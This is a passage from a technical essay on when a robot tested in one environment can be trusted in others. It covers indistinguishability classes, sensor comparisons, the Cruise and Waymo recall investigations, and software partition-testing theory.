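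Inferring the machine is also harder from a robot's logs alone than when the experimenter can choose the robot's commands. Schapire reports results by Angluin and Gold showing that it is *NP-complete* to find a machine with at most n states that fits a fixed record of inputs and outputs. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

### Grouping tests instead of states

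Schapire's thesis, part of which is joint work with Ronald Rivest, groups tests instead of states. A *test* is a sequence of commands followed by a yes-or-no question about the reading, such as "two steps clockwise, then is there a door?" Unlike the test cases discussed earlier, it has no standard of success. Two tests are equivalent if they have the same answer from every state. In a table with a row for each state, a column for each test and the answers in the boxes, partition refinement merges identical rows, while Rivest and Schapire merge identical columns. They call the number of distinct columns the *diversity* of the world.

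In A6 the diversity is two. Any test that ends an even number of cells from the robot's position has the same answer as "is there a door here?", and all the other tests are equivalent to "is there a door one step clockwise?"

The advantage appears when the robot doesn't know where the doors are. On a ring of 20 cells, each with or without a door, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns as seen from the robot's position. The robot can tell them all apart, so merging rows doesn't shorten the list. But there are only 20 different columns, one for each distance from the robot to the cell being checked. A robot that stores the 20 answers can predict every reading, and after each step it only has to shift them by one place.

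Schapire's *update graph* does the same for any finite world. It has a node for each class of tests. After the robot executes a command b, the new answer to a test t is the old answer to the test "b, then t", so an arrow labelled b runs from the class of that longer test to the class of t. The robot can update every answer by moving it along these arrows, without knowing which state it is in.

For a world with q states that the robot can all tell apart, the diversity D satisfies

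log₂ q ≤ D ≤ 2^q

The ring with unknown doors reaches the lower limit. Schapire also constructs a world that reaches the upper one, with a separate command for every subset of its states, so grouping tests can produce far more classes than grouping states. Neal Young and Dana Angluin pointed out that if the robot has a single yes-or-no sensor, the diversity equals the number of states in the smallest machine that recognises, written backwards, all the command sequences that take the robot from the start to a "yes".

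Schapire's procedure learned a machine based on Rubik's Cube, which has about 10¹⁹ states, in about two minutes on a 1980s computer. It visited about one state in a hundred trillion. The procedure learns from one continuous run, without resets. For *permutation* worlds, in which no command takes two different states to the same state, its running time has a proven limit that is polynomial in the diversity. It experiments at random and has a small chance of error, which the user can set in advance.

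All seven small worlds are permutation worlds, but a room with walls usually isn't, because a forward command can take a robot from two different starting points to the same spot against the wall. In a world with one-way passages, the robot may also enter a region it can't leave, and everything it learns from then on is about that region.

### Continuous positions

Liberzon and Mitra compute classes for robots whose positions vary continuously. In their example, a robot on a line receives a signal when it is within distance r of a landmark. It can learn its offset x − m from the landmark, but not its own position x or the landmark's position m. The same is true in a plane or in three-dimensional space, where the offset is a vector.

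This ambiguity comes from the landmark's unknown position, not from the one-bit sensor. Liberzon and Mitra show this with a robot that moves round a known circle, part of which is in range of a landmark at a known position. The robot goes round once every 2π seconds and takes a reading every T seconds, where T is a rational number. Because 2π is irrational, the robot never takes two readings at the same point, and over time its readings come arbitrarily close to every point on the circle. Suppose the robot has narrowed its position to an arc of length ε. It eventually takes a reading when the middle of this arc is within ε/4 of the edge of the signal's range, and that reading rules out at least a quarter of the arc. Repeating this shrinks the error towards zero, even though the robot cannot choose how to move.

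Their simplest method for computing indistinguishability checks a guess. Write s for a full state, including the landmark's position, and let R be a set of pairs of states that someone believes to be indistinguishable. A computer looks for two states s and s′ and a command u such that

(s, s′) ∈ R, and either h(s) ≠ h(s′) or (f(s, u), f(s′, u)) ∉ R

A solution is a pair in R that has different readings or that a single command takes out of R. If there is none, no run of any length can distinguish the two members of a pair in R, because each command leads to another pair in R. The absence of a solution is the condition for R to be a bisimulation in our strict sense, although Liberzon and Mitra call R an *indistinguishability relation*.

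When polynomials and absolute values describe the movements, the readings and R, an algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists. Liberzon and Mitra used the program z3 to check the landmark robot in one, two and three dimensions. The set of pairs with equal offsets passed, but a modified set in which one offset was larger by 1 failed. On a line, for example, offsets of r and r + 1 immediately give different readings. A successful check doesn't show that R contains all the indistinguishable pairs, because the set that pairs each state only with itself also passes.

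Liberzon and Mitra use a form of partition refinement to find the pairs without a guess. The algorithm first marks every pair of states whose readings differ. It then marks every pair that some command takes to a marked pair, and repeats this step until it finds no new pairs or reaches a preset number of rounds. After k rounds, it has marked exactly the pairs that the robot can separate in k moves or fewer. The method requires a bounded state space, finitely many readings and commands, and a way to compute exactly which states a command takes into a given set.

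They illustrate the algorithm with the landmark robot and the commands +1 and −1, and state that the pairs left unmarked are exactly those with equal offsets. That isn't quite right for these two commands. Suppose the range r is 1 metre and each command moves the robot exactly 1 metre. From an offset of 0.2 metres, the robot can reach offsets of −1.8, −0.8, 0.2, 1.2 and so on. From 0.3, it can reach −1.7, −0.7, 0.3, 1.3 and so on. In both cases, only the middle two are in range, so the readings always agree and the pair stays unmarked. The robot in their theorem can find its exact offset because it can move any distance.

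For linear systems, algebra gives the classes in a finite number of steps even though there are infinitely many states. The state is a vector x of n numbers that changes according to ẋ = Ax + Bu, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, and the readings are y = Cx. The computation starts with the rows of C. Each round multiplies the collected rows by A and adds any product that isn't a linear combination of the rows already collected. A round that adds nothing is the last, and every other round adds at least one dimension, so n rounds are enough. The vectors that all the collected rows send to zero form the *unobservable subspace*, V.

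Two start states that differ by a vector in V give the same readings under every control signal. The control adds the same amount to both trajectories, so it cancels from their difference, which always has a reading of zero. For the landmark robot on a line, the state is (x, m), A is zero and C is (1, −1), so V consists of the multiples of (1, 1), which shift the robot and the landmark by the same amount.

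This calculation assumes a sensor that reports the exact offset. A sensor that reports only "in range" or "out of range" cannot separate states that the exact sensor doesn't, and it might separate fewer. For example, a robot that stands still out of range gets the same reading forever, whatever its offset. Liberzon and Mitra prove that the one-bit sensor still separates any two states whose difference is not in V, if the controls can steer the observable part of the state to any value.

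Their method also extends to some nonlinear systems. They add a velocity v and a drag force proportional to v² to the landmark robot, and again find that shifting the robot and the landmark together doesn't change the readings. They leave open whether a one-bit sensor can separate all the remaining states in the nonlinear case.

### Better and worse sensors

A better sensor can split indistinguishability classes but never merge them. A sensor is better if the old reading can be worked out from the new one, as "door" can be from "red door". Two worlds that give the same new readings for every control signal must also give the same old ones. A coarser sensor can therefore only merge classes. Extra commands can also split classes but never merge them, because they add control signals that might reveal a difference. For example, if the landmark robot could also take a step of 0.75 metres, it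 could tell offsets of 0.2 and 0.3 apart, because the step would take it to 0.95, which is in range, or 1.05, which is not.

A better sensor doesn't always split a class, however. Suppose our ring robot could see whether the neighbouring cells had doors, as well as its own cell. It could then separate the B worlds from the rest with one clockwise step instead of two. But there would still be three classes, because the original robot could get the same information by stepping to each side and back.

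*Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (2021) describes two ways of comparing equipment that fit this example. In LaValle's ordering, one sensor dominates another if its partition refines the other's, so the sensor with the wider view is strictly better. O'Kane compares whole robots by whether one can emulate another using its sensors and movements together. By that comparison, the original ring robot can match the one with the wider view, although it needs extra moves.

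Neither ordering ranks every pair. A compass and a bump sensor each make distinctions that the other misses, so neither partition refines the other. More information isn't always desirable, for example when a robot works in someone's home and privacy matters.

Whether a coarser sensor does harm depends on the task. Saberifar, Ghasemlou and colleagues, in *Set-labelled filters and sensor transformations*, give a method for deciding whether it does. They represent the robot's software as a graph in which readings label the arrows and outputs label the nodes. They replace each reading with its coarser version and check whether any sequence of coarse readings can now lead to two different outputs. If one can, they call the change *destructive*.

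Saberifar and colleagues applied the method to a Roomba vacuum cleaner that follows a wall on its left and avoids drops in the floor. It has one wall sensor and four cliff sensors, each of which would ideally measure an exact distance. They first limited the readings to the whole-number ranges that the real sensors deliver, then reduced each sensor to one bit, and then combined all five into a single bit. None of these changes was destructive, but removing the last bit was. The single-bit robot can tell far fewer worlds apart than the original, but it sends the same movement commands as the original in every world.

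Finding the coarsest harmless sensor is much harder than checking whether a given sensor is harmless. Saberifar and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, and that even a good approximation is hard to find. Their later work, *Toward a language-theoretic foundation for planning and filtering* (2018), also considers damage to a robot's motors. *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors that suffice* (2020) addresses how to compute every sensor that is good enough for a given planning problem.

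Partition refinement can also start from a task. In an example by Sakcak and colleagues, every region of a building has one red gate and one green gate. An observer sees only the colours of the gates that a robot crosses and has to decide whether the robot always travels in the same direction, which it does as long as the colours alternate. Refinement reduces the infinitely many possible colour sequences to four groups: no gate so far, alternating with red last, alternating with green last, and no longer alternating. The observer needs to remember only the current group.

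Partition refinement doesn't always find the smallest memory that is sufficient. Rahmani and O'Kane describe a robot that senses the order in which four landmarks appear around it and must determine whether it is in a particular one of ten regions. A straightforward program for this has 15 memory states, none of which bisimulation can merge, yet a program with three states gives the same outputs. Merging bisimilar states preserves the set of reading sequences the program can process, while the smallest program may also process sequences that never occur. Finding the smallest program is NP-hard in general, whereas partition refinement is fast.

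### Leaving a pebble

A marker can split classes that walking alone cannot. Suppose the ring robot leaves a pebble on its starting cell, and its sensor reports whether there is a pebble on the current cell. Walking clockwise, the robot finds the pebble again after two steps in A2, three in B3, four in A4 and five in C5. It takes six steps in both A6 and B6, but the reading after two steps already distinguishes these rings. If there is still no pebble after six steps, the robot is in A∞. Each of the seven worlds is now its own class. The tester's runs in A4 and A∞, which covered one of three classes before, would now cover two of seven.

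The pebble adds both commands and readings. *Rendezvous of Mobile Deterministic Automata in Graphs* (2026) models this by letting a robot drop a pebble, pick one up or do neither at each step. One extra bit in the reading shows whether there is a pebble at the current location. The state also has to include where the pebble is. In A6 the robot can be on any of six cells, and the pebble can be on any of the six cells or carried by the robot, which makes 6 × 7 = 42 states instead of six.

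The map that wraps A∞ round A6 no longer matches the readings. It sends cells 0, 6 and 12 of the corridor to cell 0 of the ring, but a pebble dropped on cell 0 of the corridor doesn't appear on cells 6 and 12. To give the same readings as the ring, the corridor would need a copy of the pebble on every sixth cell, and each copy would have to appear and disappear as the robot dropped and picked up the original. The robot's readings can't rule out such a corridor, so the robot can set an upper limit on the size of its ring only if it assumes that the pebble it finds is the one it left and that nobody has moved it.

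Weinstein and LaValle's theory is for robots that leave no marks, and they list pebbles as an open problem. They note that even one pebble seems to rule out many possible worlds. Other roboticists already use pebbles. In the work that introduced the gap sensor's tree-shaped map, for example, the robot leaves recognisable pebbles so that it can tell when it has gone all the way round an obstacle.

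Michael Bender and colleagues, in *The Power of a Pebble*, studied how many pebbles a robot needs to map an unknown network of one-way passages. The junctions look alike, but the robot can tell the exits at each one apart by number. If it knows an upper limit on the number of junctions, one pebble is enough to map the network efficiently. If it doesn't, the number of pebbles it needs grows in proportion to log log n, where n is the number of junctions. With base-2 logarithms, log log n is only about 5 for a network of four billion junctions.

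## Same readings, different outcomes

A test in one world shows which commands the robot would send in every other world in the same indistinguishability class, but it may show nothing about their effects there.

### One class, one sequence of commands

Take two indistinguishable worlds, E and E′, and a deterministic controller c, which always turns the same history into the same command. Let it start both runs with the same memory, including any map or learned settings. At stage k it sends the command

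uₖ = c(y₁, u₁, y₂, …, uₖ₋₁, yₖ)

Induction on k shows that these commands agree in both worlds. Before the robot moves, it has carried out only the empty control signal. Indistinguishable worlds give equal readings for every signal, including the empty one, so y₁ is the same in both. Suppose the two histories agree up to the reading yₖ. The controller then has the same input in both worlds, so it sends the same command uₖ. The robot has now carried out the same signal u₁, …, uₖ in both, so the next reading, yₖ₊₁, is also the same. The histories and commands therefore agree at every stage.

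The proof also covers worlds with continuous time if the robot's computer takes readings and sends commands at fixed clock ticks that come at the same moments in both runs.

The assumption about memory matters because a controller can act differently on identical readings if a technician loads a floor plan of A2 before one run and a floor plan of A4 before the other. The floor plans supply the information that the door sensor could not. Controllers that make random choices need a different argument, which comes later.

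### When a verdict carries over

The whole history is the same in every environment in a class, so any verdict that depends only on the history is the same too. For example, one controller takes two steps clockwise, stops, and passes if it is on a door cell. Its last reading shows whether it is on one, so if it passes in A4, it also passes in A2, A6 and A∞.

Suppose instead that the robot must end on the cell where it started. The same two steps return it to that cell in A2 but leave it on the far side of the ring in A4. The history is D N D in both, so it doesn't show whether the robot passed.

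A verdict carries over within a class, whatever the robot does, exactly when someone who knows the class can compute the verdict from the history. If they can, equal histories give equal verdicts. Conversely, if the verdict always carries over, each possible history has a single verdict across the class, so the verdict can be looked up in a table of histories and verdicts. When the condition fails, two worlds may still give the same verdict in a particular run, but testing in one does not guarantee that the other would give the same verdict.

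Most standards that people care about only partly meet the condition. The restaurant robot described earlier has to signal that its task is complete, and its history shows whether it did, because the signal is a command. The robot also has to stand within 0.3 metres of the table. Whether the history shows this depends on how accurately its sensors measure its position.

Suppose a cat is asleep on cell 3 of A4. The door sensor doesn't respond to cats, and we assume that running over the cat doesn't slow the robot. The map that ignores the cat and wraps A4 round A2 is then a homomorphism, so the robot can't distinguish this world from A2 by its readings. If the controller patrols ten steps clockwise, it reads D N D N and so on in both worlds. In A2 the robot goes back and forth between a door and a blank wall, while in A4 it runs over the cat on its third step.

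A tester could repeat the run in A2 a thousand times without learning anything about the cat. The harmful and harmless runs produce identical robot logs, so someone has to look at the corridor to tell them apart.

The example depends on the cat having no effect on the robot's movement. If the cat blocked the way, the robot would be on cell 2 after the third step and would read D instead of N, so the two worlds would no longer be in the same class.

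### When no controller can pass

Suppose the robot has to reach the other door in A4, on cell 2, and stop there without touching the cat. In one world the cat sleeps on cell 1, and in another on cell 3. The robot must go counterclockwise in the first world and clockwise in the second. No deterministic controller passes in both, because both begin with the reading D, and the same first step hits the cat in one of them.

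Let P(E) be the set of command sequences that pass in world E. A controller sends the same sequence in every world of a class, so it passes in all of them only if that sequence is in P(E) for every E in the class. If no such sequence exists, every controller fails in at least one of the worlds, regardless of its training data, computing speed or program.

Even if every two worlds share a safe action, there may be no action that is safe in all of them, so checking the worlds two at a time isn't enough. Suppose three passages lead to the robot's charger and a cat is asleep in one of them. For any two positions of the cat, one passage is safe in both, but no passage is safe for all three.

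Worlds that the robot can't tell apart cause no problem when the same sequence of actions passes in all of them. If the cat is either on cell 3 or not in the building, two steps clockwise succeed in both cases, so the robot doesn't need to know which is true. The shared sequence can be very cautious. For example, a robot that is allowed to give up could stand still in every world. Even if each class has such a sequence, a single controller may not be able to handle several classes, because the move that would reveal the class may itself cause the robot to fail.

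When a class has no shared passing sequence, a new sensor can split it. A heat sensor that detects a warm body on the next cell clockwise would separate the two cats before the first step. Marking the world can split the class with the old sensor. If the cat's owner covers the starting door whenever the cat lies on cell 1, the first reading changes from D to N and the robot can choose the right direction. The operator can also narrow the operating area, for instance to buildings without cats. This removes one of the conflicting worlds from those the robot has to handle, without changing the robot's abilities.

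### A planner that sees more than the robot

After a failed test, engineers need to know whether better software would have helped. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) describes AIProbe, a tool for finding this out. AIProbe varies a simulator's settings to produce a wide range of environments and tasks, then runs the controller under test (the agent) on each task. A separate search program, the planner, looks for a safe sequence of the agent's available actions that completes the task. If the planner succeeds where the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If there is no safe sequence, it records an environment error.

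The planner estimates how many actions away the goal is, tries random action sequences of that length in the simulator, and continues from wherever they lead. If a sequence ends in an unsafe state, the planner goes back and tries another. It observes the full state that each sequence leads to, has a list of the states to avoid, and can undo its mistakes. The robot has none of these advantages. Mehta and colleagues nevertheless write that the planner has no privileged information, because it isn't given the simulator's rules of motion. In the terms used here, the planner looks for a member of P(E) in one world at a time.

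If an exhaustive search finds no sequence of actions that works, no controller can find one either, so a verdict of environment error also holds for the robot. A verdict of agent error is less conclusive. The planner would find the counterclockwise route with the cat on cell 1 and the clockwise route with the cat on cell 3. No controller with a door sensor can pass both tests, but AIProbe would still report an agent error for whichever run ended with the robot hitting the cat.

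This problem occurs in one of the experiments, where an agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. The agent's description of the state includes whether a cell holds lava. Out of 10,000 tasks, the planner found an average of 3,185 solvable, and the intact agent failed none of them. Mehta and colleagues then removed the lava feature. The agent failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks, and AIProbe counted all of these as agent errors. Without the feature, grids that differ only in where the lava is look the same to the agent until it steps into the lava, which ends the run. Some of these grids require different routes, so no program limited to the same inputs could have solved them all.

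In another version, the agent could observe where the lava was but received no penalty for entering it. The average number of agent errors was exactly the same. The failure counts therefore don't distinguish the agent without the penalty, which needs a better objective, from the agent without the feature, which needs more information. Mehta and colleagues designed AIProbe only to separate agent errors from failures caused by the environment, and they leave finding the particular defect to later analysis.

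An agent can make fewer errors when it loses information. In a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance task, an agent with all its inputs made about 263 errors on solvable tasks. Without the distance to the other aircraft, it made about 120, because it happened to fly faster and get out of danger.

The search timed out on about 7,700 of the 10,000 scenarios in the game Flappy Bird, leaving them unclassified. It also requires a simulator in which the same actions always have the same effect, so Mehta and colleagues could not use it to sort the failures of a simulated walking robot.

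To separate agent errors from sensor limits, a planner would have to work under the robot's own restrictions. It would look for a single rule that maps histories to commands and passes in every world of a class. If each world has a solution but no single rule passes in all of them, the fault lies with the sensors or the choice of operating area.

### Classes that change with the software

An indistinguishability class depends on the hardware, because its definition covers every control signal the robot could carry out. A particular controller uses only a few of these signals, and the worlds in which it gets the same history form a larger *controller-level class*. By the induction above, every hardware-level class lies inside a single controller-level class. In the extreme case of a controller that never moves the robot, the robot reads D in all seven small worlds, so they form one class.

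Two other controllers show how an update can rearrange the classes:

| Controller | A2, A4, A6, A∞ | B3, B6 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps clockwise | D N D | D N N | D N D |
| Two steps counterclockwise | D N D | D N N | D N N |

Under the first controller, C5 is in the same class as the A worlds. If passing means ending on a door cell, a pass in A4 guarantees a pass in C5. If engineers then reverse the direction of travel, the robot still passes in A4 but fails in C5, because it stops on cell 3, which has no door. A tester who relies on the old classes will wrongly conclude that it passes in C5. The inference from A4 to C5 was valid only for the old software, whereas the inference from A4 to A6 holds after any update.

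Software can also discard differences present in the sensor readings, as the filters of Weinstein and LaValle do. A robot that discards a difference behaves just like one that never received it, sending the same commands in two worlds that require different ones. New software can fix this only if the readings contain the difference.

We can diagnose an accident by comparing the world in which it happened with one in which the robot's actions would have been right. If the raw readings up to the decisive command would have been the same in both, the sensors could not distinguish the two worlds, at least along the path the robot took. Otherwise, the software failed to use the difference in the readings.

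### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (six metres). Cruise (2024) filed a report of an investigation into the accident with the California Public Utilities Commission, including a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

A Nissan with a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, at about 21.7 miles per hour, and thrown the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane. Until then, the Cruise car's software had correctly detected and tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian. Afterwards it recognised the pedestrian only intermittently, and for the last time about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. It still detected that something occupied the space ahead, and it began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact.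 Exponent calculated that the last moment when braking could have prevented this collision was 0.78 seconds before impact, just as the pedestrian landed in the lane. Whether the Cruise car could avoid the initial collision thus depended mainly on anticipation and stopping distance.

The dragging had a different cause. The collision software used the tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where an impact had occurred. In the last moments before the impact, its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software wrongly placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side collision. It was programmed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane,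 but an error in its map kept the software from accepting its position as a place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

If something had struck the side of the car and nobody lay underneath, pulling over would have been reasonable. The lidar readings alone might have been hard to tell apart from those of the actual accident, but the full set of readings would not have been. In the actual accident, a wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the moment of impact until the car stopped for the last time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The front left wheel had run over the pedestrian and triggered the anti-lock brakes 0.23 seconds after impact, well before the car moved off again. At 3.8 seconds the traction control reacted because the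 pedestrian was impeding the car's movement.

The car finally stopped because of another of these readings. The person under the car had caused its left rear wheel to turn by a different amount from the other three. At 5.8 seconds the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop, without identifying the person as the cause.

The readings differed, and the software discarded or misinterpreted the difference, so this was not an indistinguishability failure. Exponent found no sensor or computer faults that could have contributed. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have remained stationary.

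The evidence that the readings differed comes from the camera and the wheels. A software recall doesn't prove it by itself. Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged* reports that Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some crashes to reduce danger and disruption. New software could instead keep the car still after every collision, though the car would then block traffic. Standing still would protect a person under the car even if no sensor could detect one, because it is a safe command in both worlds.

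### Waymo's chains and gates

There is less evidence for Waymo, another operator of driverless cars. In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the incidents included collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven such collisions that NHTSA raised and nine more that Waymo reported during the investigation, none of which injured anyone.

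An indistinguishability failure would require the sensors to return the same readings for a driveway with a chain across it as for an open one. Waymo's account doesn't rule this out. In it, Waymo attributes the collisions to the way the system detected the object "or" the way it responded to the detection, and gives no cause for any single case. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several of the incidents under investigation involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". But a thin chain that is clearly visible to a person might still leave little trace in a lidar scan.

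The remedy is better evidence, because Waymo changed only the software and reported that the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. If cars with the same sensors now stop at chains they would previously have hit, and still drive through open entrances, their readings at those chains must differ from their readings at open entrances. In at least some of the collisions, the old software probably failed to use information it had. However, the recall report doesn't show how often the new software also stops at open entrances, and a reduced likelihood of collisions doesn't rule out that the sensors miss some chains.

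Another Waymo recall is much clearer. In May 2024 a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could occur when the perception system gave a pole a "low damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. The software could score only objects it had detected, so it had registered the pole and then discounted it. Waymo changed the software and added the missing edges to its maps. The map is part of the controller's starting memory, so the added edges could help even where the readings from a pole were poor.

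A company may also restrict where a robot operates when its sensors are not at fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo used weather-based limits and map changes to keep all 3,791 vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

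## Choosing one world to stand for a class

One test is enough for a class when the robot would get the same verdict in every world in it. This is always true of an indistinguishability class if the verdict depends only on the robot's history, but it may not be true of a tester's class. Since the 1970s, software testers have studied when a single input can represent a whole class of a program's inputs, and most of their results carry over to robots.

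### Reliable and valid criteria

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly chosen tests can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem is about the *criterion* by which testers decide that a set of tests is thorough, for example "at least one ring and at least one corridor". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out the two properties that they required:

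- A criterion is *reliable* if all the sets of tests that meet it agree, so that the program passes either all of these sets or none.
- A criterion is *valid* if, whenever the program has an error, at least one set that meets the criterion exposes it.

If a criterion has both properties, passing a single set is enough to show that the program is correct. If the program had an error, it would fail some set because the criterion is valid, and then it would fail all of them because the criterion is reliable.

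The ring controller that walks two steps clockwise and has to end on a door cell fails only in B3 and B6. The criterion "one ring and one corridor" is valid because a tester might pick B3, but unreliable because a tester might pick A4 instead. The criterion "A worlds only" is reliable but not valid, because the controller passes in all four.

For any given program, every criterion is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error that no permitted set exposes, so the program passes all the permitted sets and the criterion is reliable. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May credit this observation to Weyuker and Ostrand. They also report Howden's 1976 result that no computable criterion meets both requirements, which turned researchers towards practical approximations.

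Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, moved the requirement from the criterion to the classes. In a *revealing* class, the program handles either every input correctly or none, so one test shows whether it is correct for the whole class. Bougé calls the belief that a class has this property a *uniformity hypothesis*, and points out that it concerns the program and its specification, not how testers pick tests. A software update can therefore make it false. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, describes such hypotheses as the gap between passing the tests and being correct.

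Perfect classes always exist, but finding them takes as much work as proving the program correct. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, show this with a program that sorts triangles into types such as equilateral and isosceles. They group the triangles by the right answer and the program's actual answer, which gives classes such as "isosceles, but the program answers equilateral". These classes are perfect because the program is either right about every triangle in a class or wrong about every one. The program is correct exactly when all the classes where the two answers differ are empty. Testing many triangles without finding one in those classes doesn't show that they are empty. Only a proof can show that, and it would make the tests unnecessary.

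### Spread tests and random tests

Imperfect classes may still help testers find faults. To measure how much, let θ be the *failure rate*, the chance that the robot fails in a randomly chosen world. All of n independent random tests pass with probability (1−θ)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

P(random) = 1 − (1−θ)ⁿ

Now divide the worlds into classes. Class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, each in a world chosen at random from that class. The chance of at least one failure is

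P(spread) = 1 − ∏(1−θᵢ)^nᵢ

where ∏ means that we multiply the terms for all the classes. If class i contains a share pᵢ of all cases, the overall failure rate is θ = Σpᵢθᵢ. Three cases show how much depends on where the failures are:

| Classes | Tests | P(spread) | P(random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely classes, one of which always fails | 10 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Ten equally likely classes, each failing in a tenth of its worlds | 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
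| One class with 99% of cases that fails 10% of the time, and one that never fails | 2 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In the first case, one of the ten spread tests must land in the failing class, while ten random tests all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In the second, every test has a one-in-ten chance of failing, so spreading the tests across classes makes no difference. In the third, one of the two spread tests goes to a class with only 1% of the cases and no failures. Two random tests will probably both land in the large class, and their chance of finding a failure is 1 − 0.901², or about 0.19.

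Even in the first case, which favours classes as much as possible, their advantage is limited. As the number of classes rises and the failure rate falls correspondingly, random tests remain at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as effective as tests spread over the classes. Earlier simulations by Duran and Ntafos had found little difference between the two methods. In one of their settings, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the settings of that model and found that random tests were always at least 80% as effective as spread ones. Making the classes more uniform improved spread testing only a little. It helped more to have a class with a much higher failure rate than average, especially if random tests seldom landed in it.

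Classes are therefore most useful to testers who already suspect where the faults are. Hamlet and Taylor propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that changed late, failed before or make their designer uneasy. They also recommend classes for rare catastrophic failures, which random tests would probably miss. But once engineers have fixed the faults a class was meant to expose, passing its tests is weak evidence that the program has no other faults.

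Showing that failures are rare takes far more than one test per class. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about 4.6 million random tests without a failure. At one minute per test, a single robot would need nearly nine years. One successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Hamlet and Taylor argue that choosing the classes cleverly cannot make up the difference.

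*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes some negative conclusions about partition testing and shows its usefulness. Much of the apparent conflict depends on how testers divide their tests among the classes.

### How many worlds to take from each class

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined when classes help. One of their results, as Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) recount in *Proportional sampling strategy*, is that tests spread across the classes do at least as well as random ones if all the classes have the same size and receive the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended this to classes of different sizes. Giving each class tests in proportion to its size is the only allocation that guarantees, for every program, that spread tests do at least as well as the same number of random ones.

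The reason is short. Let nᵢ = npᵢ. The chance that all the spread tests pass is then the n-th power of

∏(1−θᵢ)^pᵢ

which is a weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which is Σpᵢ(1−θᵢ) = 1−θ. The spread tests are therefore at most as likely as the random ones to miss every failure.

In the third case above, proportional sampling would put 99 of every 100 tests in the large class, which is impossible with only two tests. For such situations, Chen and colleagues suggest testing each class once, then giving each further test to the class with the fewest tests for its size. With ten tests and classes of 60, 30 and 10 worlds, the classes get six, three and one. Testers don't have to fix the total in advance, so they can stop early or carry on.

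Proportional sampling is a cautious choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it is always best. Its benefit can be small. In an experiment with errors planted in published programs, dividing the inputs into equal parts and testing each part once improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at most.

A single class may need many tests. If the robot fails in one in ten of the worlds in a class, it takes 29 random picks to have a 95% chance of finding a failure. If it fails in one in a hundred, it takes 299. Each test has to use a newly picked world rather than repeat an earlier run.

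Testers may also want several tests of a class when the same failure has several causes. In *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System*, Poskitt, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a small water-treatment plant where the pressure across a filter could become dangerously low if someone tampered with one valve or switched off two pumps. Search programs usually found only the easiest way to cause a failure. The researchers let the user define when two tests count as the same, for instance when they require the same manipulations, and steered the search away from repeats. They found 33 different tests for 16 unsafe states, about twice as many as before.

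A class needs tests near its edges, because the software may draw the boundary in a different place from the tester. Suppose a robot must stop for anything within 0.50 metres, but a programmer has typed 0.45. Tests at 0.2 and 2 metres both pass. *Boundary tests* at 0.49 and 0.51 metres expose the mistake. Passing both shows that the software's limit lies between those distances, provided it has only one limit. A robot with the correct limit that ignored obstacles between 0.2 and 0.3 metres would still pass both boundary tests, so testers also need some worlds from the interior of the class.

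### Treating a class as a guess

*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) treats a tester's class as a guess that stands until a test contradicts it. Experts first choose categories, such as time of day and whether there is a vehicle ahead, and divide each into elements, such as day and night. Inputs with the same element in every category form a class. An evaluation function gives each test a result, such as whether the software was right about the vehicle. The classes have *believed equivalence* as long as all tests in the same class have the same result.

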